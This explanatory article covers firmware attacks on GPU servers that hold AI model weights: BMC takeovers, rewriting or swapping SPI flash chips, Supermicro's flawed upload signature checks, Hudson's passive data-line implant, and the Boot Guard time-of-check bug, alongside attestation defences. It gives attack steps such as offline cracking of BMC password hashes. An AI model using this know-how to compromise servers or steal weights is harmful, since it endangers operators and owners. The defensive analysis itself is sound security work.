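# JTAG and SPI-flash substitution attacks on GPU server firmware, and how hardware verification defends against them

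## Where a GPU server keeps its boot firmware, and who could change it

A GPU server is a computer built around several graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the arithmetic when companies train and run AI models. Before the operating system starts, separate processors on the circuit boards switch on the power, start the main processor (CPU), set up the network cards and prepare the GPUs. Each of them runs firmware, which is software specific to one piece of hardware. The part that runs first after power-on is the boot firmware, usually stored in a flash memory chip on the board. Anyone who rewrites the chip's contents or replaces the chip controls what the processor does from then on. An attacker can also connect an outside tool through JTAG, a test and debug connection, to take control of a processor directly.

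Virus scanners, access rules and most other defences run on top of this firmware, so an attacker who controls it can get round them. On an AI server, the obvious target is the model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because anyone with a copy of them can run the model.

### The parts that boot from their own firmware

NVIDIA's *DGX B300 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.08.1*, the August 2026 release notes for a current GPU server, lists 21 separately versioned pieces of firmware, including those for the power supplies and solid-state drives. Six of the 21 are on the tray that holds the GPUs.

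The most powerful of these parts is probably the baseboard management controller (BMC), a separate computer on the server board that administrators use to power, monitor and update the server remotely. *Lights Out* (Moore, 2026), a survey of these controllers, describes the BMC as having its own processor, memory, flash and Linux system, and as running whenever the server has mains power, even when the host (the main server) is off. A single login gives control of the host's keyboard, screen, power, boot media and firmware updates. Some models can also read the host's memory. HPE's iLO 4 can do so through a 16 MB window, and in 2019 researchers used the controller to read the NotPetya malware's keys from a locked host. Model weights normally pass through host memory on their way to the GPUs, so an attacker with such a window could copy them without running any program on the host, unless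 the CPU encrypts that memory.

NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports 18 vulnerabilities in a widely used BMC firmware package and nine working exploits. From the BMC, NVIDIA's security team could read and write the flash chip that holds the CPU's boot firmware. By changing a setting stored on that chip, they disabled Secure Boot, which checks the operating system's loader.

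The CPU's boot firmware is called UEFI firmware (BIOS in older documents). It finds the operating system's loader, checks it and runs it. An attacker who controls the UEFI firmware can skip the check, start an altered operating system and read whatever that system reads, including model weights.

The GPUs also have boot firmware, called the VBIOS. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, describe a boot process that runs only firmware signed by NVIDIA and a root of trust on the GPU chip, which is a component that the other checks assume works correctly. An attacker who got past this process would be running firmware on the device that holds the weights in its memory during computation. Published flaws can be much less serious. The UAE Cyber Security Council lists one in the VBIOS of Hopper GPUs that could let a tenant write to an unsupported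 registry and possibly cause a denial of service.

The same notice describes a more serious flaw in the HMC, the GPU tray's own management controller. An administrator of the BMC, the motherboard's controller, could also become administrator of the HMC, and from there run code and read data. A second hardware generation, the newer GB200, GB300 and B300 systems, had a flaw with the same effect, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23337* (2025), an entry in the vulnerability database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute.

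NVSwitch chips connect the GPUs to one another over links that NVIDIA calls NVLink. What an attacker could read there depends on encryption. NVIDIA explains that its Protected PCIe mode, which gives all the GPUs of a server to one protected virtual machine, lets data cross NVLink in plain text, because encrypting it would slow some workloads down. This traffic contains intermediate results and, in some ways of splitting a model over several GPUs, the weights themselves. Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, has hardware that encrypts NVLink traffic at nearly full speed, according to a reply in the developer-forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*

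An FPGA is a programmable logic chip whose circuit depends on a configuration file, the bitstream, that it loads at start-up. A CPLD is similar but smaller. Server designers typically use both to sequence power and reset signals and to route signals between other parts. These chips may never handle model weights, but anyone who controls another chip's reset line can disrupt that chip's start-up. Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor point out in *SoK*, their review of more than fifty attacks on circuit boards, that cryptography cannot protect communication between a processor and simple digital logic, because such logic cannot take part in a cryptographic protocol.

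The last group is network cards, which in the B300 are ConnectX-8 cards and a BlueField-3, a card with its own processors. Weights that a server loads from networked storage arrive through such cards, and a stolen copy could leave the same way. heise online's *Nvidia security vulnerabilities* reports a BlueField flaw that could let someone with local access to the management interface change the card's configuration.

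None of this firmware is stored on the operating system's disks, so wiping them does not remove an implant from it. In 2021, the security company Amnpardaz found malware called iLOBleed in HPE's iLO controllers. In real attacks, it stayed in the controller and repeatedly erased the server's disks. Amnpardaz guessed that the aim was to make a reinstalled system lose its data again, according to The Record's *Threat actor uses HP iLO rootkit to wipe servers*. Updating the controller did not remove the malware either, because it blocked the update and showed the administrator a fake one (Hulshof, *DIVD-2021-00039*). HPE told The Hacker News that it had patched the underlying vulnerability in 2017 (*HP Rootkit Data Wiping Attacks*, 2021), so owners who had installed the patch before an attack were protected against its use.

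### Flash chips and debug ports

A GPU server usually keeps its boot firmware on a small, separate flash memory chip, which retains its contents without power. The processor reads the chip over the Serial Peripheral Interface (SPI), a simple connection with a handful of wires. The firmware is small too. For the NVLink switch trays in its GB200 racks, NVIDIA's update files are about 65 MB for the BMC, 17 MB for the BIOS and 11 MB for the FPGA. Unless its write-protection settings prevent it, an SPI flash chip stores whatever data it receives, whether from the processor that boots from it, another processor on the board such as the BMC, or a tool that somebody attaches by hand.

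Engineers use a debug port, usually JTAG, to stop a processor, inspect it and change what it does next. Manufacturers need the port to test boards and normally lock it before shipping. If it is open, an attacker can control the running processor without changing the flash, so comparing the flash with the original finds no difference. That control lasts until the next restart, unless the attacker also uses it to write to the flash. Some debug access needs no cable. Two common BMC chips, the ASPEED AST2400 and AST2500, contain bridges that give software with administrator rights on the host access to the BMC's entire memory and its flash controller. Moore notes that the chips ship with these bridges enabled and that firmware has to switch them off. SecuriTricks' *CVE-2025-23337* (2025) classifies the HMC flaw in the GB200, GB300 and B300 as unsafe debug access too, although the attacker in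 that case starts from the BMC.

### Hashes, signatures and certificates

The defences depend on three pieces of cryptography. A hash function turns a file of any length into a number of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-384, a common hash function, produces a 384-bit hash. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one bit gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same hash. A hash can therefore identify a firmware image, but it doesn't show who made the image, because anyone can compute a hash.

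A signer creates a digital signature from a file's hash and a private key, which the signer keeps secret. The signer publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to check that the holder of the private key signed exactly that file. For GPU servers, the manufacturer signs each firmware image when it releases it. A security chip in the server also signs reports about the firmware it finds, using a private key that stays inside the chip.

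The checking party also needs to know whose public key it is. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular holder. Certificates form chains in which one covers the device's key, the next covers the key that signed the first certificate, and so on up to a certificate authority whose public key the checking party already has and trusts.

NVIDIA's *Switch System Attestation View* describes the GB200 switch tray, where the BMC, the FPGA, the CPU and the NVSwitch chips each have an external root of trust (eRoT). The eRoT is a separate security chip that authenticates the component's flash and reports on it. Each component has two flash units for its firmware image. The eRoT hashes with SHA-384 and signs its reports with ECDSA P-384, and its certificate chain ends at NVIDIA's own authority. CPLDs on these trays also have updatable firmware, but the document's list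 of reporting parts does not include them.

### Secure boot, measured boot and attestation

Suppose an attacker has changed one instruction in the stored firmware of an NVSwitch on such a tray.

Secure boot starts only firmware whose signature is valid. Before the switch starts, a trusted component computes the hash of the stored image and checks it against the manufacturer's signature. If an attacker has altered the image, its hash no longer matches the signature, and the attacker can't sign the new image without the manufacturer's private key. The switch therefore does not start the altered firmware.

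Under measured boot alone, the trusted component computes the same hash and records it, as a measurement, before the firmware runs. It does not compare the hash with a reference value, so altered firmware still starts, but the attacker's code runs too late to prevent the hash from being recorded.

Attestation sends the recorded measurement to a verifier, a computer outside the server. The verifier first sends a nonce, a fresh random number. The eRoT signs the measurement together with the nonce and returns both through the BMC. The verifier follows the certificate chain up to NVIDIA, checks the signature, confirms that the nonce is the one it sent, and compares the measurement with the reference measurement, the value that the manufacturer published for the genuine firmware. The altered firmware's measurement doesn't match, so the verifier can keep work away from the machine. A BMC under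 the attacker's control could withhold the report, but it could not forge one without the eRoT's key, and an old report would contain the wrong nonce. Attestation cannot undo anything the altered firmware did before the report arrived.

An attacker could also install an older release with a known flaw instead of an altered image. The manufacturer's signature on it is genuine, so secure boot lets it run unless a separate check rejects old versions. But its measurement differs from that of the current release, so a verifier that accepts only the current reference measurement will reject it. This is one reason to report measurements even where secure boot works correctly.

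"Secure Boot" is also the name of a narrower function of UEFI firmware. As Nertney and Mandakolathur explain, the UEFI firmware compares the signature of the operating system's loader with certificates in the motherboard's non-volatile memory and halts if the check fails. This protects the step after the firmware but not the firmware itself. NVIDIA's testers could turn it off because its setting was stored in flash that the BMC could write to.

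### Five attackers

How strong these checks must be depends on what an attacker can access. The table assumes a server with no special protection for its flash. The times are estimates of how long access lasts, and a change to the flash can remain long after access ends.

| Attacker | Can reach the flash? | Can reach the debug port? | For how long? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote intruder on the BMC | Yes, by software: the BMC's own flash and often the CPU's | Not the connector; on some designs, debug functions open to software | Until somebody notices, possibly months |
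| Tenant of a bare-metal server | Sometimes, through the channel between host and BMC | Not the connector; on some designs, debug functions open to software | The rental period |
| Someone in the supply chain | Yes, by hand | Yes | While the board is in their hands, perhaps days |
| Data-centre technician | Yes, with the case open | Yes, with the case open | Minutes to hours per visit, over many visits |
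| The machine's owner | Yes | Yes | Without limit |

A remote attacker needs a network path to the BMC and either a password or a flaw. Operators are supposed to keep these controllers on isolated networks, but many do not. Moore found 83,659 of them on the public internet in 2026. Among all the hosts in his scan, 24,129 gave out a password hash without requiring a login, and an attacker can test guesses against that hash for as long as they like. Flaws are not rare either. In June 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA added one in AMI's MegaRAC, a widely used BMC firmware, to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers exploit. In their talk *Breaking BMC*, NVIDIA researchers Tereshkin and Zabrocki described chaining about a dozen bugs to get from a remote MegaRAC controller they knew nothing about to a persistent implant in the server's SPI flash.

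A bare-metal tenant rents a whole physical server and has full administrator rights on it, with no provider software beneath the operating system. The host can usually reach the BMC through an internal channel, which on many servers requires no password. Eclypsium, a firmware-security company, tested the risk this creates on IBM's SoftLayer cloud in 2018. Its researchers rented a server, flipped a single bit inside a comment in the BMC firmware, added a BMC user account and returned the machine. They then rented the same machine under another customer account, identifying it by its serial numbers. The added user was gone, but the flipped bit, the old BMC logs and the old root password remained. In a statement quoted by Tech Monitor, IBM acknowledged that an attacker with access to the system could overwrite the BMC firmware, but it rated the problem low severity. Eclypsium rated it 9.3 out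 of 10, which seems more accurate because the next customer would have had no way to notice a real implant.

GPU servers have had similar vulnerabilities. INCIBE's *CVE-2022-42275* (2023) describes a flaw in the BMC of NVIDIA's DGX A100 that let the host write to its own boot flash without authentication and bypass Secure Boot. MITRE's *CVE-2023-34335* (2023) records the same problem in AMI's firmware. Providers can restrict the host's access to the BMC. NVIDIA's *DGX H100/H200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 24.07.1* (2024) describes a new way to cut the direct path from the operating system to the BMC's management interface, and a new setup option that limits the host's access over IPMI, the older management protocol. Both are optional, so what a tenant can reach depends partly on how the provider configured the machine.

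The other three attackers have physical access to the board. Someone in the supply chain can open a server in a factory, warehouse or repair shop, or intercept it on the way to the customer, before the buyer has taken any measurements. They can also supply a part that was bad from the start. Moore mentions counterfeit components and second-hand riser cards, which then share an unauthenticated management bus with the BMC. A technician has less time per visit but can come back and knows what each machine does.

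Both would find the board much easier to attack than the inside of a chip. Harrison and colleagues estimate that the features an attacker must handle on a board are between a hundred and a million times larger than those on a chip, so ordinary tools such as soldering irons, microscopes and JTAG adapters are enough. Many security designers therefore treat attacks inside the chip as too expensive to be worthwhile and concentrate on the board. That assumption is less safe when the attacker is a state that wants the weights of a leading model, and Harrison and colleagues make an exception for such adversaries.

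The owner has everything the technician has, plus unlimited time. Makers of games consoles have treated owners as attackers for years, because players solder in extra chips to run copied games. A company that runs its model on somebody else's GPU server has the same problem. Confidential computing, the mode that Nertney and Mandakolathur describe, aims to keep a user's data from the people who own and operate the machine.

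## Rewriting or replacing the flash chip

An attacker can get altered firmware into a processor by rewriting its flash chip with software, by reprogramming or swapping the chip by hand, or by adding a component that alters the data after it leaves the chip. Rewriting or reprogramming the chip changes its contents, so anyone who reads it with a tool they trust can find the change. An added component doesn't change the chip's contents, so reading the chip won't reveal the attack.

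### Rewriting the flash with software

On many servers, the BMC can write to the flash chip that holds the UEFI firmware, so an attacker who controls the BMC can too. Write protection that the CPU applies to its own accesses does not stop writes from the BMC.

NVIDIA's security team followed this whole path in its test of AMI's BMC firmware, working from a copy of the firmware without the source code. By NVIDIA's account, the testers started with the password hash that the BMC sends before login, a weakness known since 2013. Obtaining the hash requires a valid user name, and the testers identified valid names from small differences in the BMC's response time. They then used one of the BMC's programming interfaces to read the complete user database, where the firmware stored the encrypted passwords next to their decryption keys.

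The team first took over the host without touching its flash. They used the BMC's remote keyboard and screen to change the boot options in the operating system's loader, which gave them a command line on the host without a password. Secure Boot was off on that machine, but NVIDIA notes that an attacker could have turned it off through the same remote screen unless the owner had set a password on the UEFI settings.

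The change to the Secure Boot setting in the host's flash came after that. Such a write bypasses the settings menu, so a password on that menu would presumably not have prevented the change.

NVIDIA does not report replacing the UEFI code itself, which would have been a harder test because some CPUs check the code's signature before running it. Settings are easier to attack because the firmware has to change them in normal use, so the manufacturer can't sign them in advance. A server can therefore verify its code correctly and still start with settings that an attacker chose.

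On the DGX A100, an attacker on the host could write to the host's boot flash without authenticating or controlling the BMC, because of a flaw in how the BMC handled IPMI commands (CVE-2022-42275). NVIDIA found the flaw itself, rated it 7.7 out of 10, and fixed it in BMC firmware 00.19.07. The rating assumes no effect on confidentiality, which seems too optimistic for a machine that handles model weights, since altered boot firmware could read them. CISA's April 2025 assessment in the CVE record listed no known exploitation.

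The same bulletin describes two flaws in the server's UEFI firmware that also exposed the flash chip. One let a local user with elevated privileges read, write and erase the chip, and the other let a privileged user switch off its write protection. An owner who had updated only the BMC was still exposed to both. Owners of the DGX Station A100 and A800 also had to wait for a fix. NVIDIA's list of security bulletins shows CVE-2022-42275 again for those machines in February 2024, thirteen months after the flaw became public.

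On some servers, a compromised BMC can run code on the host without rewriting the host's flash. Moore describes how Dell's controllers present small disk volumes to the host during start-up, and the CPU runs the code on them before loading the operating system. An attacker who controls such a BMC can supply that code at every start.

### Why Supermicro's signature check accepted altered images

The BMC also has to protect its own flash, so the running firmware checks the manufacturer's signature on any uploaded BMC firmware before writing it to the chip. On Supermicro servers, this check accepted altered images, and the company needed three rounds of patches and about a year to fix it.

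*Broken Trust* (Ivanov, 2025), by a researcher at the firmware-security company Binarly, explains how the signature check worked. The BMC took Supermicro's public key from its own flash and the signature from the uploaded image. It then read a table, also in the uploaded image, that listed the regions the signature covered. It joined those regions end to end, hashed the result and compared the hash with the signature.

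The table was the weak point because it came with the image, so whoever sent the image chose which bytes the BMC would hash. An attacker could take a genuine image, move the signed content into unused space, and point the table there. They could then put altered code in the location the BMC boots from. The BMC hashed the genuine copy, found that it matched Supermicro's signature, and wrote the whole image to its flash, including the altered code that the signature did not cover.

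NVIDIA's team found this flaw, CVE-2024-10237, and Supermicro released a patch in January 2025. The patch restricted where the listed regions could be and which of them could count as signed. Binarly's researchers bypassed the patch by placing a false table ahead of the real one, because the BMC searched the image for the table and used the first one it found. This bypass became CVE-2025-7937. The researchers also found a similar flaw, CVE-2025-6198, in other Supermicro products that used a different form of the table.

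The Hacker News (2025) gives the two flaws medium severity scores of 6.6 and 6.4, probably because the attacker first needs administrator access to the BMC. CISA lists no known exploitation of either flaw but rates the technical impact of both as total (CVE Program, *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass*, 2025; GCVE, 2025). The impact matters more than the score to someone deciding whether a used or rented server is safe, because an intruder who briefly had administrator access could leave behind firmware that survives a password change.

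Ivanov tested CVE-2025-6198 on the X13SEM-F, a motherboard that Supermicro advertises with a hardware root of trust for its BMC firmware. The board still ran his altered image because at start-up it checked only the bootloader, the small program that loads the BMC's operating system. He had altered the kernel, the core of that operating system, whose only protection was the faulty check at upload.

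Supermicro's next two patches also failed. *Have you patched?* (Ivanov, 2026) describes how Binarly's researchers bypassed both. One of these patches had removed the restrictions that the first patch introduced. A Binarly advisory on one of the incomplete fixes notes that an attacker need not upload the image personally but could trick an administrator into installing it. Supermicro released the final patches in January 2026. On one type of board, the BMC now requires the table it uses to be in a fixed region that the signature covers, so changing the table also changes the hash. On the other type, the rules no longer allow any important region to be moved.

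Ivanov considers the flaws fixed, with two reservations. First, Supermicro still signs with the same keys, so the old, vulnerable images still have valid signatures, and only the new position rules block them. Second, on the X13SEM-F, the new checks run in the BMC's ordinary operating system, whereas the earlier ones ran in a protected environment. An attacker with full control of that operating system might be able to skip them. That is a serious weakness, because the checks should stop an intruder who already controls the BMC from staying there. Ivanov reports tests on two motherboards and none on a GPU server.

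### How many BMCs an outsider can reach

Most of these attacks start with a login to the BMC. In 2026, two research groups counted how many BMCs accept connections from the public internet and how many of those make it easier for an outsider to log in.

The security company Lava found 36,872 addresses that answered IPMI requests on 6 May. Of these, 24,650 returned a password hash before login, the same weakness that NVIDIA's testers used. An attacker can then guess the password offline, so the BMC records no failed attempts. Help Net Security's *Exposed BMCs hand out password hashes before login* reports that more than half of the controllers that responded were Supermicro's. New Supermicro servers come with a password of exactly ten capital letters, printed on a sticker. Lava estimates that eight GPUs could try all 26¹⁰ (about 141 trillion) possible passwords in an hour. HPE's factory passwords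 are shorter, and in Lava's laboratory eight GPUs needed 32 seconds per hash.

Lava also tried this on two machines at an American company that rents bare-metal GPU servers and permits such tests. It recovered both factory passwords but did not log in. It reported the problem, and the company fixed it.

Moore's company, runZero, published its own counts at two conferences in August. The counts differ because the company searched in different ways. For the Black Hat talk, Moore worked from a list of addresses he had compiled with the search engine Shodan. The figures from his DEF CON talk, which Kerner reported for Network World, also include results from probing the whole IPv4 address range.

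| Scan | Devices that answered IPMI | Devices that gave out a password hash |
|---|---|---|
| Lava, 6 May 2026 | 36,872 | 24,650 |
| Moore, Black Hat | 40,634 | 24,129 |
| Moore, DEF CON, as reported by Kerner | about 51,000 | 23,000 to 25,000 |

The groups agree closely on the number of devices that give out password hashes. An attacker still has to guess the password from the hash, and a long random password would withstand this. Moore therefore gives a separate figure for devices that an attacker could break into easily. He counts weak or default passwords, chains of flaws that bypass the login, and flaws that let an outsider run code, but not most of the leaked hashes. The vulnerabilities he disclosed in August raised that share from 8% to 21% on the public internet and from 12% to 30% on companies' internal networks. According to Kerner, some of the exposed devices hold a million dollars'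 worth of GPU hardware and have a web login without a password.

runZero's *Lights Out BMC Research* lists eight affected families of products, including Supermicro's, Dell's and HPE's controllers and OpenBMC, an open-source BMC firmware. NVIDIA uses OpenBMC on its BlueField network cards, and Kerner describes a flaw in it that lets an attacker log in as any user. Many of the vulnerabilities had no patch when Moore presented them.

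All of these figures measure access and don't show that anybody has replaced firmware. BTW Media points out that a reachable address doesn't reliably identify one server, since several machines can share an address and addresses can be reassigned after the scan. Techzine reports that Lava does not claim large-scale exploitation. To alter the firmware, an intruder who logged in would still have to get past the signature check on uploads or find another route to the flash.

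### Reprogramming or swapping the chip by hand

Someone who has the server open does not need a login. They can attach a programming tool to the flash chip and write new contents, or replace the chip with one they prepared earlier. The upload check that Supermicro spent a year repairing doesn't run in either case, because the BMC's software isn't doing the writing. The only remaining defense is any checks the processor makes when it starts.

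On older BMCs, there may be nothing to stop an attacker who rewrites the flash chip. In 2018, A. Theodore Markettos, a hardware-security researcher at Cambridge, examined the firmware for a Supermicro board for *Making sense of the Supermicro motherboard attack*, published on Light Blue Touchpaper. The file contained plain machine code and was exactly 32 MiB long, a common size for flash chips, which suggested that the factory copied it to the chip unchanged. As far as he could find, the BMC chip would also run OpenBMC without any signature check. Newer boards have more protection, but perhaps not enough. The X13SEM-F checked only its bootloader at start-up, so an attacker who wrote an altered kernel straight to the flash would probably have succeeded without using any of Ivanov's flaws.

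Reprogramming the flash chip changes its data but leaves the original chip in place. Replacing it gives the attacker more freedom, because the new chip does not inherit the old one's write-protection settings. The replacement could also be a device that imitates a memory chip, supplying genuine firmware during a check and different firmware afterwards. A chip's markings are weak evidence that it is genuine. *Modchips of the State*, the annotated text of a 2018 talk by the firmware researcher Trammell Hudson, describes counterfeit serial chips with the same markings as the originals but completely different circuits inside. Hudson adds that X-ray inspection would not necessarily tell them apart.

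Hudson mentions that many high-security sites replace the flash chips in new servers with chips they have programmed themselves, which removes anything a previous holder of the board had written to the flash. An ordinary firmware update is less certain to remove it. In a comment under Markettos's article, the administrator of a computing cluster said his team updates the BMC and UEFI firmware on every server before using it. That overwrites a simple alteration, but only if the firmware already on the machine actually installs the update.

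### Altering the data on its way from the chip

An attacker can also leave the flash chip and its contents intact and change what the processor receives. Hudson built a hardware implant in 2018 to test whether this could work against the BMC of a Supermicro board.

He wanted a device that could eventually pass for a tiny resistor that the board already had on the line carrying data from the flash to the BMC. Because of this disguise, the device connected only to that line and had no power supply, so it had to run on the small current from the signal. It also had no access to the BMC's requests to the chip, so it had to work out from the passing data which part of the flash the BMC was reading.

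The implant had no power of its own, so it couldn't produce the voltage that represents a 1. It could only change ones to zeros, by interrupting the signal so that the BMC read a 0.

This rules out most of the firmware as a target. The attacker cannot make the BMC receive a 1 where the flash holds a 0, but the other three combinations of stored and wanted bits are possible. If the stored and wanted bits are both random, the attacker succeeds with probability 3/4 for one bit and (3/4)ⁿ for *n* bits in a row. For 16 bytes (128 bits), that is about one in 10¹⁶. Compressed data looks much like random data, and this BMC stored both its kernel and its main file system in compressed form.

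An implant that can only change 1s to 0s can still produce any content in a blank area of flash, because erasing a flash chip sets all its bits to 1. Hudson found blank space in the area where the BMC keeps its settings. While the BMC was reading that area at start-up, the implant replaced part of the blank space with a new version of a settings file, which the BMC then executed as a script. The script only printed a message to prove that it had run.

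The implant worked about half the time in emulation and about once in eighty attempts on real hardware. The prototype was also larger than the resistor it was meant to replace. Hudson attributed the unreliability to his own limited skill in electronics. He argued, plausibly, that a modern chip of the right size could easily hold the necessary circuits, but he didn't build one.

Markettos suggested that an implant might need to make only a small change. The BMC's bootloader included an option to load the operating system over the network. If the manufacturer had left that option enabled, which he called a substantial "if", the change could make the BMC fetch an operating system from the attacker. A firewall that blocks the BMC's outgoing connections might stop this attack.

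Reading the flash chip would not reveal Hudson's implant. The chip still holds the original data, and a programming tool reads it in a different pattern from a BMC starting up, so the implant does not activate. An investigator who records the signals during start-up will also get the original data if the instrument is attached on the chip's side of the implant. To see the altered data, the investigator would have to measure at the BMC's own contacts, which are much harder to reach. Replacing the flash chip leaves the implant in place, although the implant may stop working if the new firmware has a different layout.

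A signature check by the processor would catch the alteration because the processor hashes the altered bytes it receives. The checking code must be inside the processor chip, where the implant can't alter it, and the processor must run the same copy of the firmware that it checked. A separate security chip that reads the flash on the processor's behalf detects the alteration only if the implant is between the flash and the security chip.

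The check also has to cover the region that the implant alters. Hudson chose the settings area partly because some BMCs check the signature on their bootloader. A signature check on the firmware's code alone would have missed his demonstration, and would also miss a change to the Secure Boot setting like the one NVIDIA's testers made. Firmware that never runs a settings file as a program would have stopped this attack. Hudson thought that an implant on the BMC's serial console would be far easier to build. On one large manufacturer's board, he found that the console gave full control of the BMC without a password, so an attacker using it wouldn't have to get past a signature check.

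### What attackers have done, and what Bloomberg alleged

iLOBleed, the malware in HPE's iLO controllers, is the best-documented case of attackers altering a server's firmware in the field. Moore dates its presence on the affected controllers to about 2020, a year before Amnpardaz described it. Its fake update also shows why a version number on an administrator's screen is weak evidence. Nothing published suggests that its authors used it to copy anything as valuable as model weights.

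Other incidents show that attackers got into BMCs, but not that they changed the firmware. Moore lists the JungleSec ransomware of 2018 among them. Lava found a ransom demand posted on an iLO login page, but nobody has confirmed that the server's data was encrypted. Eclypsium knew of no attacks using the AMI flaw when AMI released its patch in March 2025, according to BeyondMachines' *Critical authentication bypass vulnerability in AMI MegaRAC BMC software*. CISA listed the flaw as exploited that June, without describing what attackers did once they were in.

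The strongest evidence of tampering by hand comes from the documents that Edward Snowden leaked. According to Hudson's summary, the US National Security Agency (NSA) intercepted shipments of equipment such as Cisco switches, opened the packaging, installed implants, resealed everything and sent it on to the buyer. An internal catalogue listed hardware implants for Dell servers as well as firmware-only implants. The documents show that a state had the tools and a routine for installing them, but not how many servers it altered.

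The most famous case remains an allegation. In October 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that a unit of the Chinese army had tiny chips added to Supermicro motherboards during manufacture. The chips supposedly connected to the BMC and affected almost 30 companies, including Apple and a major bank. Bloomberg cited 17 anonymous sources and stood by its story.

Everyone named in the story denied it. Amazon's head of information security wrote that the company had never found modified hardware or malicious chips in Supermicro boards. Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, said it did not happen, and the US Director of National Intelligence said he had seen no evidence of it. Supermicro called such an implant practically impossible because no outsider would know enough about its designs. Hudson's prototype refutes that argument, since he needed little more than the public data sheet of a standard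 flash chip.

But showing that an implant can work does not show that anybody installed one. Bloomberg printed an artist's impression, not a photograph of a real implant. Owners took their servers apart after the story appeared but reached no agreement. Sophia D'Antoine of River Loop Security was commissioned to examine a Supermicro board and found a component soldered to a test point. It looked suspicious, but an X-ray showed that it was an ordinary inductor. Markettos thought the technical account made sense but saw "few facts, and much supposition".

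Hudson also doubted the method. Factories scan bare boards and test them electrically, so they would probably detect an extra connection or a chip buried between the layers. They also usually don't know where a given board will end up, so an attacker would have to alter many boards to reach one target, and any of the boards' owners might discover the chip. The NSA documents describe intercepting a single shipment, which avoids both problems. GPU server buyers worried about implants probably have more reason to worry about shipping than about manufacturing.

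There appears to be no published case of an attacker altering a GPU server's boot firmware. Researchers and manufacturers found the known flaws in these machines themselves. The lack of published attacks is only mildly reassuring, because an owner who relies on the BMC's own reports would not notice a well-made successor to the iLOBleed rootkit.

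## Changing firmware during or after the signature check

A valid signature shows that the bytes a processor hashed came from the manufacturer. Checking it keeps altered firmware out only if the processor then runs those same bytes, and stops if the check fails. Attackers have gotten around this with time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) attacks, in which they supply different bytes after the check, and with fault injection, in which they disturb the chip so that it skips the check or gets the wrong result.

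### Reading the same address twice

Suppose an attacker has replaced a flash chip with a device that imitates it, and the processor reads one block of firmware twice.

| Step | What the processor does | What the device supplies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the block and computes its hash | The genuine block |
| 2 | Compares the hash with the signed value and finds a match | Nothing |
| 3 | Reads the same address again, to run the code | An altered block |

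The cryptography works correctly throughout. The signature is genuine and the hash matches, but the processor never hashed the bytes it ran.

To prevent this, a processor can copy the block into memory inside the chip, hash the copy, and run only the copy. This is difficult early in start-up because the main memory doesn't work until the firmware has set it up. Until then, the processor has only the flash chip and its own cache, a small, fast memory that keeps recently read data. Some simpler chips run code directly from flash without copying it, which is called execute in place.

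ONEKEY's *Making TOCTOU Great again* describes an attack on one such chip, the ESP32 microcontroller. The researchers put genuine firmware for a small web server on one flash chip and a copy with a changed web page greeting on another. Secure boot blocked startup from the altered chip. But when they started from the genuine chip and then switched to the altered one, the server delivered the changed page. The manufacturer, Espressif, recommended encrypting the flash, which prevents an attacker without the key from choosing what the altered code will do. ONEKEY considers this only a partial fix because the chip might still run whatever random instructions a damaged block decrypts to. Some small controllers on server boards may also run code directly from flash, but ONEKEY did not test any.

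### How Boot Guard read the flash again

In 2019, Peter Bosch and Trammell Hudson found that PCs using Boot Guard, Intel's hardware check on UEFI firmware, read some of the firmware from flash again after checking it. Many GPU servers have Intel CPUs, so the flaw matters for them too, although the published demonstrations used ordinary PCs.

Intel has published little about how Boot Guard works. Hudson (2020), in *Sleep Attack*, pieced together this sequence from his own observations and other researchers' work:

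1. The CPU copies a small Intel module from flash into its cache, checks Intel's signature on it and runs it.
2. The module obtains the hash of the computer manufacturer's public key, which the manufacturer has permanently written into one-time fuses.
3. Starting from that key, the module checks two signed files. The second contains the expected hash of the initial boot block, the first part of the UEFI firmware.
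4. The module reads the boot block into the cache, computes its hash and compares the two.

If the hashes differ, many machines shut down immediately, but some manufacturers configured theirs to do nothing. The boot block then has to check the rest of the firmware. Boot Guard does not cover the area where the firmware stores its settings.

The module read the boot block into the cache, and the CPU then ran that cached copy. This was safe as long as the copy stayed in the cache. But later in start-up, the firmware set up main memory and turned off the cache while still running code from the boot block. The CPU then fetched the next instructions from the flash chip, and nothing checked them again.

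Bosch, a computer science student at Leiden University, noticed this while trying to install open-source firmware on his laptop, according to Computerworld's *New Intel firmware boot verification bypass enables low level backdoors*. He took the finding to Hudson, who had built the 2018 Supermicro implant.

Hudson and Bosch (2019) presented the attack in *Now You See It* at the Hack in the Box conference in Amsterdam on 9 May. They attached a device to the flash chip, and the CPU ran their unsigned code. The device then supplied genuine data again, so the computer finished booting normally.

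Measured boot would not have revealed the attack either, because the firmware hash it stores in a register of the TPM, a security chip that holds measurements, came from the genuine bytes. Jiang's *Add new feature that evacuate temporary to permanent memory (CVE-2019-11098)*, a set of changes an Intel engineer posted in July 2020, confirms that an attacker could replace the code while both the Boot Guard check and the TPM value stayed normal. A remote verifier would therefore receive a correctly signed report with the right measurement from a machine under the attacker's control.

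An attacker needs physical access to the flash chip. According to Computerworld, Bosch told the news site CSO that an experienced attacker could replace it with a rogue chip in 15 to 20 minutes. A data-centre technician could easily find that much time. Hudson had already designed an emulator the same size as a real flash chip. *BootGuard TOCTOU*, an advisory from TianoCore, the project that maintains the open-source UEFI code, rates the flaw medium with a severity score of 7.1, although scores of 7.0 and above are high in that scoring system. The higher rating seems right for a server that handles valuable weights, because the attack defeats the two checks that the server's owner would rely on.

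### Intel's fix and what it leaves open

Intel's engineers had to make sure that the firmware never read from the flash chip again after the check. This was hard because parts of the firmware kept pointers (stored memory addresses) to code and data in flash. Any pointer the engineers missed could cause another unchecked read.

The central change in the fix (Kubacki, 2019, *MdeModulePkg/PeiCore*) copies the firmware modules into main memory once that memory works and updates the pointers to refer to the copies. The early code comes from the cache, which holds the bytes that Boot Guard checked, so the copying does not introduce another unchecked read. The CPU then runs only the copy in memory. Intel also changed the measured-boot code to account for the move when it computes hashes.

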